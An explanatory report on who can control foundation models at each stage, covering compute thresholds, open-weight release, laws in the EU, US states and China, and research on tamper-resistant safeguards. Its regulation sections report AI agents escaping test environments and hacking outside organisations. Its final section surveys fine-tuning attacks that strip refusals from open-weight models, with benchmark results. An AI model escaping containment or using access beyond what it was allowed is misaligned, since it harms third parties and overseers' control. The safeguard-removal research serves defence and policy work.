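# Controlling foundation models before and after release: who can act, at what stage, and what public weights put out of reach

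## What is a foundation model, and who can control it at which stage?

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer trains on very broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the most familiar kind; others produce images, steer robots or predict the shapes of proteins. European Union law calls much the same thing a general-purpose AI model. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Few organisations can pay that, and many others build on their models. A model can end up in products that its developer never planned and may never hear of. Who can still control it depends on the stage it has reached and on who has a copy.

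Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a long report from Stanford University. They had also considered "language model", which was too narrow, "pretrained model", which described a technique and missed the change in how people build AI, and "general-purpose model", which failed to convey that such a model is unfinished. A foundation is incomplete by itself and supports whatever people build on it. The name was also a warning, because a defect in the foundation passes to every model that someone adapts from it. In 2021, nearly all leading language systems were already adapted from a handful of models such as Google's BERT.

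### How a developer makes one

Foundation models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Engineers also call weights parameters, and measure a model's size by counting them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little each time the model makes a mistake. When training stops, the weights hold what the model has learned and can be stored in computer files. Anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model, or train it further to change what it does.

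Developers first collect text, images or other material, remove duplicates, and may take out content that they do not want the model to learn from, such as dangerous technical knowledge. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next and gives the model most of its knowledge. A language model typically learns by predicting the next word in a passage. The passage already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which contains broad knowledge but is not yet much use to an ordinary customer.

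Fine-tuning makes the base model more useful by training it further on a smaller set of examples. A developer can show the model good answers to imitate, or let it try many answers and reward the better ones, which is called reinforcement learning. Developers usually also teach the model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. Other people with access to the model can fine-tune it again later for their own purposes.

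Deployment puts the model into use, normally as one part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Safeguards, meaning any measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, can be part of the model or of the surrounding system. Someone who copies only the weights also gets the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but not a filter that checks requests and answers, because the filter is a separate program.

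Bommasani and colleagues divided the process of building and using a foundation model into five stages (data creation, data curation, training, adaptation and deployment) and noted that a different organisation might carry out each one, which is now common.

### Training compute

Several laws attach duties to a model once its training compute passes a threshold. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, and the unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

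training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about 4 more operations. A model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens therefore takes about 3.15 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train.

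Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters process any given token. For these models, the formula should use the number of active parameters. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Each trillion tokens of training therefore takes about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP; using the full parameter count would give an answer more than thirty times too high. A developer with its own records doesn't need to estimate. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a small model trained on consumer graphics cards, adds up the measured training time instead of using the formula, and the total is equivalent to about 22,500 hours on a single card.

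Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can predict it before training starts, but it is a rough measure of what a model can do, and it has been getting worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent progress to later stages of training and to letting models work longer on each question once they are in use. Distillation makes compute an even less reliable measure, because a developer who trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one copies some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating the computation behind them.

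### From closed to open

A developer can share a finished model in many ways. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and later papers have mostly refined that scale.

At the closed end, only the developer's own staff can use the model. The next level is hosted access, where the model stays on its provider's servers and the public uses it through an app or website, as with the image generator Midjourney. Through an application programming interface (API), another form of hosted access, a customer's program sends requests to the model and gets answers back. Some providers also let customers fine-tune the model through the API. The customer supplies examples, and the provider runs the training on its own machines, so the weights stay there.

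The next step differs in kind because the developer releases the weights themselves. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model; examples include Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Some developers also publish the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

Some arrangements fall between keeping a model closed and publishing its weights. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and watches for problems between steps. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. A developer can also gate downloads, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes as giving identified people, such as vetted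 researchers, access to parts of a model. Solaiman considers gating a real but unreliable barrier, because people with access can pass the files to others.

A model can also be released in two ways at once, as many developers publish the weights and run a hosted version. Customers pay for the hosted version partly because the largest models will not run on an ordinary computer, so some people who are allowed to download a model cannot run it themselves.

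People often call open-weight models "open source", usually incorrectly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition, quoted in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025), requires that everyone be free to use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. Most open-weight releases don't meet this definition because the developer withholds the training data and code needed for serious study. Llama also fails the requirement of free use because Meta's licence restricts how people can use it. Critics call the looser use of "open source" "open-washing".

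Publishing more than the weights matters a great deal for science, because nobody can reproduce a model from its weights alone, but it matters less for control. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that access to the weights is what allows someone to repurpose a model, whatever else the developer withholds. On that reasoning, publishing the weights affects control more than publishing the model's other components.

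### One model's supply chain

One company can build on another's model, as happened with Kimi K2.5. In March 2026 the American company Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, launched Composer 2, a coding model it had built on Kimi K2.5.

Such a chain starts with a chip maker, in this case Nvidia, whose B300 chips Cursor used for its share of the training. Cloud companies buy chips like these in bulk and rent out time on them, though some AI developers own their machines. Moonshot was the upstream developer, the organisation that trains the foundation model. Upstream developers that publish their weights usually do so on a model hub, a website that stores models for others to download. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, held more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues.

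Cursor took a different route to Kimi's weights, going through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership, according to a public statement from Moonshot that Willison (2026) reproduces. Fireworks provides inference (running a trained model) on its own computers for paying customers, and also offers reinforcement learning as a service.

Cursor, the downstream developer, changed Kimi substantially. It first continued the model's pretraining on data that was mostly computer code. It then applied reinforcement learning in settings that imitate real sessions in its own product, rewarding coding style and good communication and penalizing habits such as leaving to-do lists unfinished. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computation behind the final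 one. If so, Cursor's training used roughly three times as much computation as Moonshot's. Fine-tuning usually uses far less than the original training, so it is not obvious in this case whose model Composer 2 is.

Cursor was also the application maker. A programmer using the tool could not have learned about Kimi from the launch announcement, which left it out. Cursor confirmed the connection after users noticed traces of it. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, treats this as a general problem, in which a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The investigation looked at Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash as well as Anysphere. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026)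 lists customer assistance, coding and inventory among the companies' uses. The committees are concerned with Chinese developers, but a company could rename an American open-weight model just as easily.

The chain from chip maker to user is therefore a simplification. Cursor held two positions in it, Fireworks supported both training and use, and the hub may have played no part. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub, describes the same pattern across the industry, where steps run in parallel, repeat or are skipped, and one firm often does several jobs.

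### Who holds which control

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends dividing responsibility according to each actor's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. This is sensible, but applying it requires knowing who controls what. Partnership on AI offers a starting point, a list of 15 measures and the actors best placed to carry out each. It names the upstream developer as a primary actor for 12 of them. The other three are moderating the models on a hub, adding safety measures for a particular use, and enforcing consequences against people who break the rules, which falls to hosting services and application makers.

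The table below lists the main controls by stage. Its last column shows whether the holder of each control needs the only copy of the weights. A developer counts as having the only copy, even if the weights are stored in several places, when every copy is on machines that it controls or on machines whose operators have agreed to follow its instructions.

| Stage | Controls available | Who holds them | Does the holder need the only copy? |
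|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Supplying or refusing chips and computing time; selecting and filtering data; legal duties based on planned compute | Chip makers and cloud companies; upstream developer; governments | No. The weights do not exist yet. |
| Training | Teaching refusals; making safeguards harder to remove; marking the weights so that others can recognise them; testing for dangerous abilities | Upstream developer, sometimes with outside testers | No, to put a safeguard in. Yes, to correct it later in every copy. |
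| Release | Withholding the weights; staged or gated access; licence terms; guidance for users; removal from a hub | Upstream developer; governments, through law; model hub, for the files it stores | Yes, for withholding, staging and gating. No, for licences, guidance and removal from a hub. |
| Adaptation | Screening customers' fine-tuning through an API; fresh safety training and tests after a change; hub rules on modified models | Upstream developer, for a hosted model; downstream developer; model hub | Yes, if the upstream developer is to screen every change. No, for the others. |
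| Use | Filtering requests and answers; monitoring; suspending accounts; updating the model or shutting it down | Whoever runs the model: upstream developer, inference provider or application maker | Yes, to reach every user. No, to cover the holder's own service. |

The last column matters most because a developer can lose everything marked "yes" at once by publishing the weights. A filter on a hosted model covers every user because every request has to pass through the provider's machines. If the developer publishes the weights, the filter still works on the developer's own service, but a blocked user can take the same request to another company or a private computer, where the filter does not exist. Suspending an account or shutting the model down likewise has no effect on copies run elsewhere. A provider can correct a flaw in a hosted model for all users at once, whereas the developer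 of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. A leak or theft of the weights has the same effect as publishing them.

The controls marked "no" survive publication in weaker form. The effects of filtered data and refusal training remain in the weights, but anyone who has the weights is free to train the model further. A licence still applies, but the developer may not know who has the model. Other companies gain controls that the developer has given up. A request to Composer 2, for example, goes to Cursor and to whichever company runs the model for it, and need not pass through Moonshot. Those companies can filter and monitor their own customers' requests. They have more control when a model is as large as Kimi, which has a trillion parameters, because most people who want to use it will have to rent someone else's machines.

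## What can governments require before a model is released?

Before release, the upstream developer is the easiest party for a government to regulate, because it is a single organisation and has the only copy of the weights. By the end of 2026, the European Union, China and three American states had passed rules for such developers, and the US federal government was running a voluntary review. Most of these rules require developers to test their models, record the results and report accidents. Only China requires companies to get clearance before opening a service to the public.

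### Why laws count computation

A law on foundation models has to separate the few that might be dangerous from the many that are not, preferably before training ends. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, but its developer knows roughly how much computation training will take, because it has to reserve chips and money months ahead. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) notes that the EU's computation threshold relies on this knowledge. A regulator can also check the developer's figure against chip purchases and computing logs. Because few organisations can afford the largest training runs, a high threshold spares everyone else the paperwork.

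Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The rule of thumb from the previous section gives:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about an eighth of California's threshold of 10²⁶. The EU would require a full risk assessment from the developer, while California's frontier AI law would require nothing. To reach California's threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 167 trillion tokens. The run is also hard to hide, because it takes 10,000 chips about five weeks if each manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100.

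A mixture-of-experts model like Kimi K2.5 would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's training-compute threshold, because the calculation counts only its active parameters, which are a small fraction of the total.

### Chips and cloud companies

Governments can also restrict access to hardware. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, along with much of the equipment for making them. Such controls can work because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A shortage of chips limits what a developer can train and how many customers it can serve, but it doesn't affect weights that other people have already downloaded.

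How well the controls have worked is disputed. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. They cite OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. They suggest the controls may even have helped China by pushing it to build a cheap, self-sufficient industry and give its models away.

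The figures don't support so strong a conclusion. Usage on one service depends on price as well as ability, and nobody can observe how far Chinese developers would have got with all the chips they wanted. An article in Just Security makes the more modest claim that export controls delay competitors but don't create a lead by themselves. A more serious problem for the policy is that Beijing has begun to turn chips down, which leaves Washington little leverage as a supplier. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that when Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying it, although the H200 outperformed the domestic chips available to them.

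Cloud companies matter because a developer that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold California later adopted. It also led the Commerce Department to propose, in January 2024, that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that trained a large model with potential for use in cyberattacks. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note, before the cloud proposal became a binding rule.

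### The rules side by side

| Rules | Who is covered | Main duties | Can the authority block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or of models the Commission designates | Notify the Commission within two weeks; test the model and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | No approval needed in advance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. |
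| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
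| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to New York's; annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| China's filing rules | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch | Yes |
| US review under the order of 2 June 2026 | Developers of closed models with advanced cyber abilities, if they volunteer | Give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release | No formal power |

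### The European Union's two tiers

The EU's AI Act has a lower tier for all general-purpose models and an upper tier for those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold for the lower tier at about 10²³ FLOP of training compute, for models that generate language, images or video. Article 53 requires providers of these models to write technical documentation for regulators, give downstream companies the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

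Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has met the threshold or will meet it, but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to reduce the risks it finds, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft.

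The Act exempts providers of open-source models from writing documentation for regulators and downstream companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, change and redistribute the model freely, and the weights are public along with information about the model's architecture and use. Charging for the model ends the exemption, as do many restrictions on use. For example, Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and under the guidelines, limits of that kind disqualify a model. Teichmann, following the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, still finds it unclear how much openness the Act requires, and warns that a generous reading would leave powerful models outside the rules while a strict one would discourage useful open development.

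Open models also lose their lighter treatment when they pose systemic risk. Teichmann explains that treatment by arguing that a provider that has given the weights away can no longer supervise their use, so the burden moves to whoever deploys them. That can't be the whole explanation, since the provider of a very large open model has lost just as much control. But a provider can test any model before release, because testing doesn't require control over later copies. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps providers comply with the Act, allows for the difficulty of monitoring open-weight models after release by emphasizing earlier safeguards, documentation and warnings to users.

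The Commission has had power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can examine a model, require its provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing an open-weight model would legally take it off the European market, but copies people had already downloaded would still work.

The first test of these powers concerns events inside laboratories. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude hacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. Officially, the Commission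 has only asked both companies for information and is studying their replies.

The companies have a plausible defence, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that lawyers were already contesting that reading in October, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape from testing. The Act's wording supports both sides. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and including development would mean little if nothing before release counted. If the companies' reading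 prevails, the EU's safety duties will apply only once a model reaches the market, and they may not cover a dangerous model that its developer used only for internal research.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish basic information about the model by the time of release, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

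New York's and Illinois's laws build on the same idea. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York has opened registration for large developers ahead of 1 January 2027. New York requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), Illinois will be the first state to require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. An auditor could discover that a company's staff don't follow its published framework, which someone reading only the framework could not.

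None of the three laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, but some of its duties depend on a company's revenue. A small company that crossed the compute threshold and published its weights would therefore have fewer duties than a large company that kept a similar model on its own servers, even though only the large company could still correct its model or shut it down. The state laws may also be short-lived. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override some state ones.

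### China's filing system

China's requirements apply to services and have no compute threshold. A company that wants to offer generative AI to the public must first pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. More than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Products must display their filing numbers. After launch, the regulator can fine a provider or suspend its service.

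Graylin and Rosenwasser use China's example to argue against the claim that review before release would stifle an AI industry. The 700 filings are good evidence on that narrow point, but weaker evidence of safety. Özcan and colleagues found that China's 2023 measures, which cover both open and closed models, concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and pay less attention to testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. A model could pass because it avoids forbidden political topics and still be good at writing malware. The filing requirement also applies to what a company offers to the public in China, so it doesn't cover someone who downloads the same company's weights and runs them abroad.

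### Is computation the wrong thing to measure?

Critics of compute thresholds object that a model's danger depends on its abilities, and that developers keep getting more ability out of each unit of computation. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of capable models. Distillation adds to the problem, because a small model trained to reproduce some of a large model's abilities can stay far below 10²⁵ FLOP.

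Lawmakers have closed some of the gaps. The EU counts the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, and California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the rules by moving work from pretraining to a later stage. But if a developer trains a model to copy the answers of someone else's model, neither counts the computation used to train the original. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of computation.

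Defenders of thresholds reply that they are used only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Özcan and colleagues concede that size is no longer a perfect measure of ability or risk, but argue that much larger models are still often more capable. The developer of a large model that turns out to be harmless will have done some unneeded testing and paperwork. If a small model turns out to be dangerous, the European Commission can place it in the upper tier on other grounds, including its test results and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

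This is a good reply as far as the most advanced developers are concerned. If new dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, a compute threshold will catch them there. The threshold does much less about the cheaper models that reproduce those abilities a year later, many of which have public weights. The Commission can designate such a model only once someone has noticed what it can do, and by then people may already have downloaded it.

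### The voluntary US review

The federal review avoids the problem by testing abilities directly. President Trump created it with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs officials to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, then decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".

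A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". The two sides choose these partners together so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a compulsory licence for new models. A president would struggle to create one alone because US courts expect Congress to clearly authorise rules of such economic importance.

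A direct test of ability catches a distilled model as easily as an expensive one, but it doesn't give developers the advance notice that a compute threshold does. They can't calculate the result before training, and they can't run the test themselves because it is secret. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners were unknown to the public and much of the industry. Theresa Payton, chief information officer in George W. Bush's White House, told Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP* that nobody understood well what would get a model into trouble. The order's test is also narrower than the European one because it measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens could fall below its threshold.

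The detailed framework is secret, but the White House showed it to selected companies on 4 August, and people briefed on the meetings described it to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the review, developers store the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access to it and log who uses it. Officials asked for models close to their public form, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix serious problems. A later Axios *Scoop* (2026) found no process for companies to report publicly on accidents that a model causes before its release, such as the breach of Hugging Face.

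Developers may find it hard to refuse in practice, because those that want to stay on good terms with Washington have reason to volunteer. The framework gives the government no general authority to approve or block releases, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only, and events in June support that description. The Commerce Department used export controls that month to restrict two of Anthropic's hosted models. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

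### Should the review cover open-weight models?

The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, but people who have seen the framework say it covers only closed models and explicitly places no restrictions on open ones after release. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes this partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. They feared that officials would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for the distillation of American ones. MacCarthy agrees with them that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he doesn't think this means open models should be exempt from review.

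MacCarthy mainly argues that publishing the weights is a business decision with no bearing on whether a model is dangerous. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing the newer model less rigorously just because more people will be able to have it. He adds that the open-weight model Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

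Opponents answer that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them, sometimes in minutes, and criminals would then use a different model from the one officials approved. MacCarthy himself gives an example. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy replies that fine-tuning and distillation can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, and that nobody takes this as a reason to build closed models without safeguards.

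The two cases differ more than that reply suggests. The provider of a closed model can inspect the data a customer uses for fine-tuning, or close the account, but nobody has that control over a downloaded model. A review can still account for this if testers first remove the safeguards, as an attacker would, and measure what the model can do without them. The order's cyber test is supposed to measure ability anyway, and the result would be especially useful for an open-weight model, because the developer could still decide not to publish the weights.

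Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy raised a more practical objection in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework depends on cooperation before release, and Chinese developers have little reason to cooperate with the US government, so it was never suited to models such as Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Restrictions on who may use or buy those models would be a separate policy. His argument is convincing for Chinese developers, but it doesn't justify leaving out Meta or other American companies that publish weights.

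Exempting open models also affects competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, told Axios that the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies, since their models would face no review while closed American models would. Fortune reports that some smaller and open-source developers fear the opposite, that safety frameworks a few large companies discuss privately with the government will entrench closed models.

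MacCarthy would go further, making review compulsory and banning models that fail. Enforcing such a ban on weights that are already public is much harder than reviewing them before release. He would also make compliance a condition of access to the American market for both foreign and domestic models, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part and the United States something to bargain with. Mitchell reports that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, which would be a first step in that direction. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) examined the framework in mid-October, when the government had still not published it and it was unclear which models it covered.

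## Can safeguards be trained into a model so that they survive modification?

The only safeguards in every copy of an open-weight model are those its developer trained into the weights. The developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or leave that material in and then train the model to refuse dangerous requests or suppress what it has learned.

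Refusal training and filtering the training data can each make a newly downloaded model fairly safe, but they differ in tamper resistance. This is how well a safeguard survives modification, whether the person modifying the model wants to remove the safeguard or only to adapt the model to a new job. Refusal training has very little tamper resistance. Filtering has more, but someone who has the missing data can still train the model on it cheaply.

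### Why refusals are shallow

During pretraining, a model learns dangerous knowledge along with harmless knowledge. Refusal training then mostly changes how the model responds to requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, relays the argument that safety fine-tuning is often a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. Further fine-tuning can remove the wrapper, and the abilities return quickly because the model doesn't have to relearn them.

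OpenAI gave its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, some extra training. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on general tests held up (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of one topic and keep the rest. RMU, a well-known method, pushes the model's internal activity on the forbidden topic towards random noise. Circuit breaking, another method, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. Both can work well until someone fine-tunes the model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At first, a model treated with RMU was much worse at predicting medical text than a model trained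 on little of it. With fine-tuning, the RMU model lost most of that handicap almost immediately, whereas the other model improved gradually. Rathi and Radford conclude that it is extremely hard to remove an ability from a model that already has it, because models don't store knowledge in a way that lets anyone cut out one topic cleanly.

### What TamperBench found

Until recently it was hard to compare these defences because each group of researchers tested its own differently. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Some of the tampering was innocent, such as fine-tuning on harmless data, and some was malicious.

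Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they maximised harmfulness without this limit, one model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. A model with such reduced ability might agree to help with anything but be of little use to a criminal.

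Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, based on whether an answer complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. The worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for those with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence. Size doesn't seem to help, since in a preliminary test the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 0.93 under an attack that took the 8-billion version to 0.83.

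The hardened models did little better. TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated attacks, lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version. Some of the loss came from incorrectly formatted answers and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences themselves, each to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful.

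Fine-tuning for harmless purposes also made models more harmful, with little loss of ability. A hospital or bank that fine-tunes a model on its own documents can therefore weaken the model's refusals without knowing it. Hossain said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that today's defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe no matter who modifies it.

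TamperBench measures whether a model still refuses, not whether its answers are correct. A model that no longer refuses may give a detailed, convincing and wrong answer about how to grow a pathogen. Hossain and colleagues also studied only defences based on refusal, not those that make a model lack dangerous knowledge, so their results don't settle which kind lasts longer.

### Thousands of steps or several hundred?

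Resistance to fine-tuning is usually measured in steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and its weights are then adjusted once. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred steps when outsiders test them.

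Part of the gap comes from measuring fine-tuning in examples in some cases and in steps in others. With 16 examples in a batch, 300 steps use 4,800 examples, so the same defence could survive "thousands of examples" and fail after "several hundred steps". But the difference in units can't explain why outsiders have repeatedly broken methods designed to resist tampering, often within dozens of steps.

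A better explanation is that inventors test against weaker attacks, which would let them honestly report success. Casper and colleagues point out that methods which train a model against simulated tampering each cover only a narrow range of tampering, and that results depend heavily on the attacker's settings. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack that used at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. On one model, Booster cut the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 whichever model they used and however they had tuned the defence.

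Newer defences try to withstand longer attacks by simulating them during training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for hundreds of steps and records the change in its weights. Each time, it then trains the original model to keep refusing when that change is added to its own weights. PATCHER uses each simulated attack for many steps of the defence, whereas earlier methods computed a new one for every step, so simulating long attacks took too much computation.

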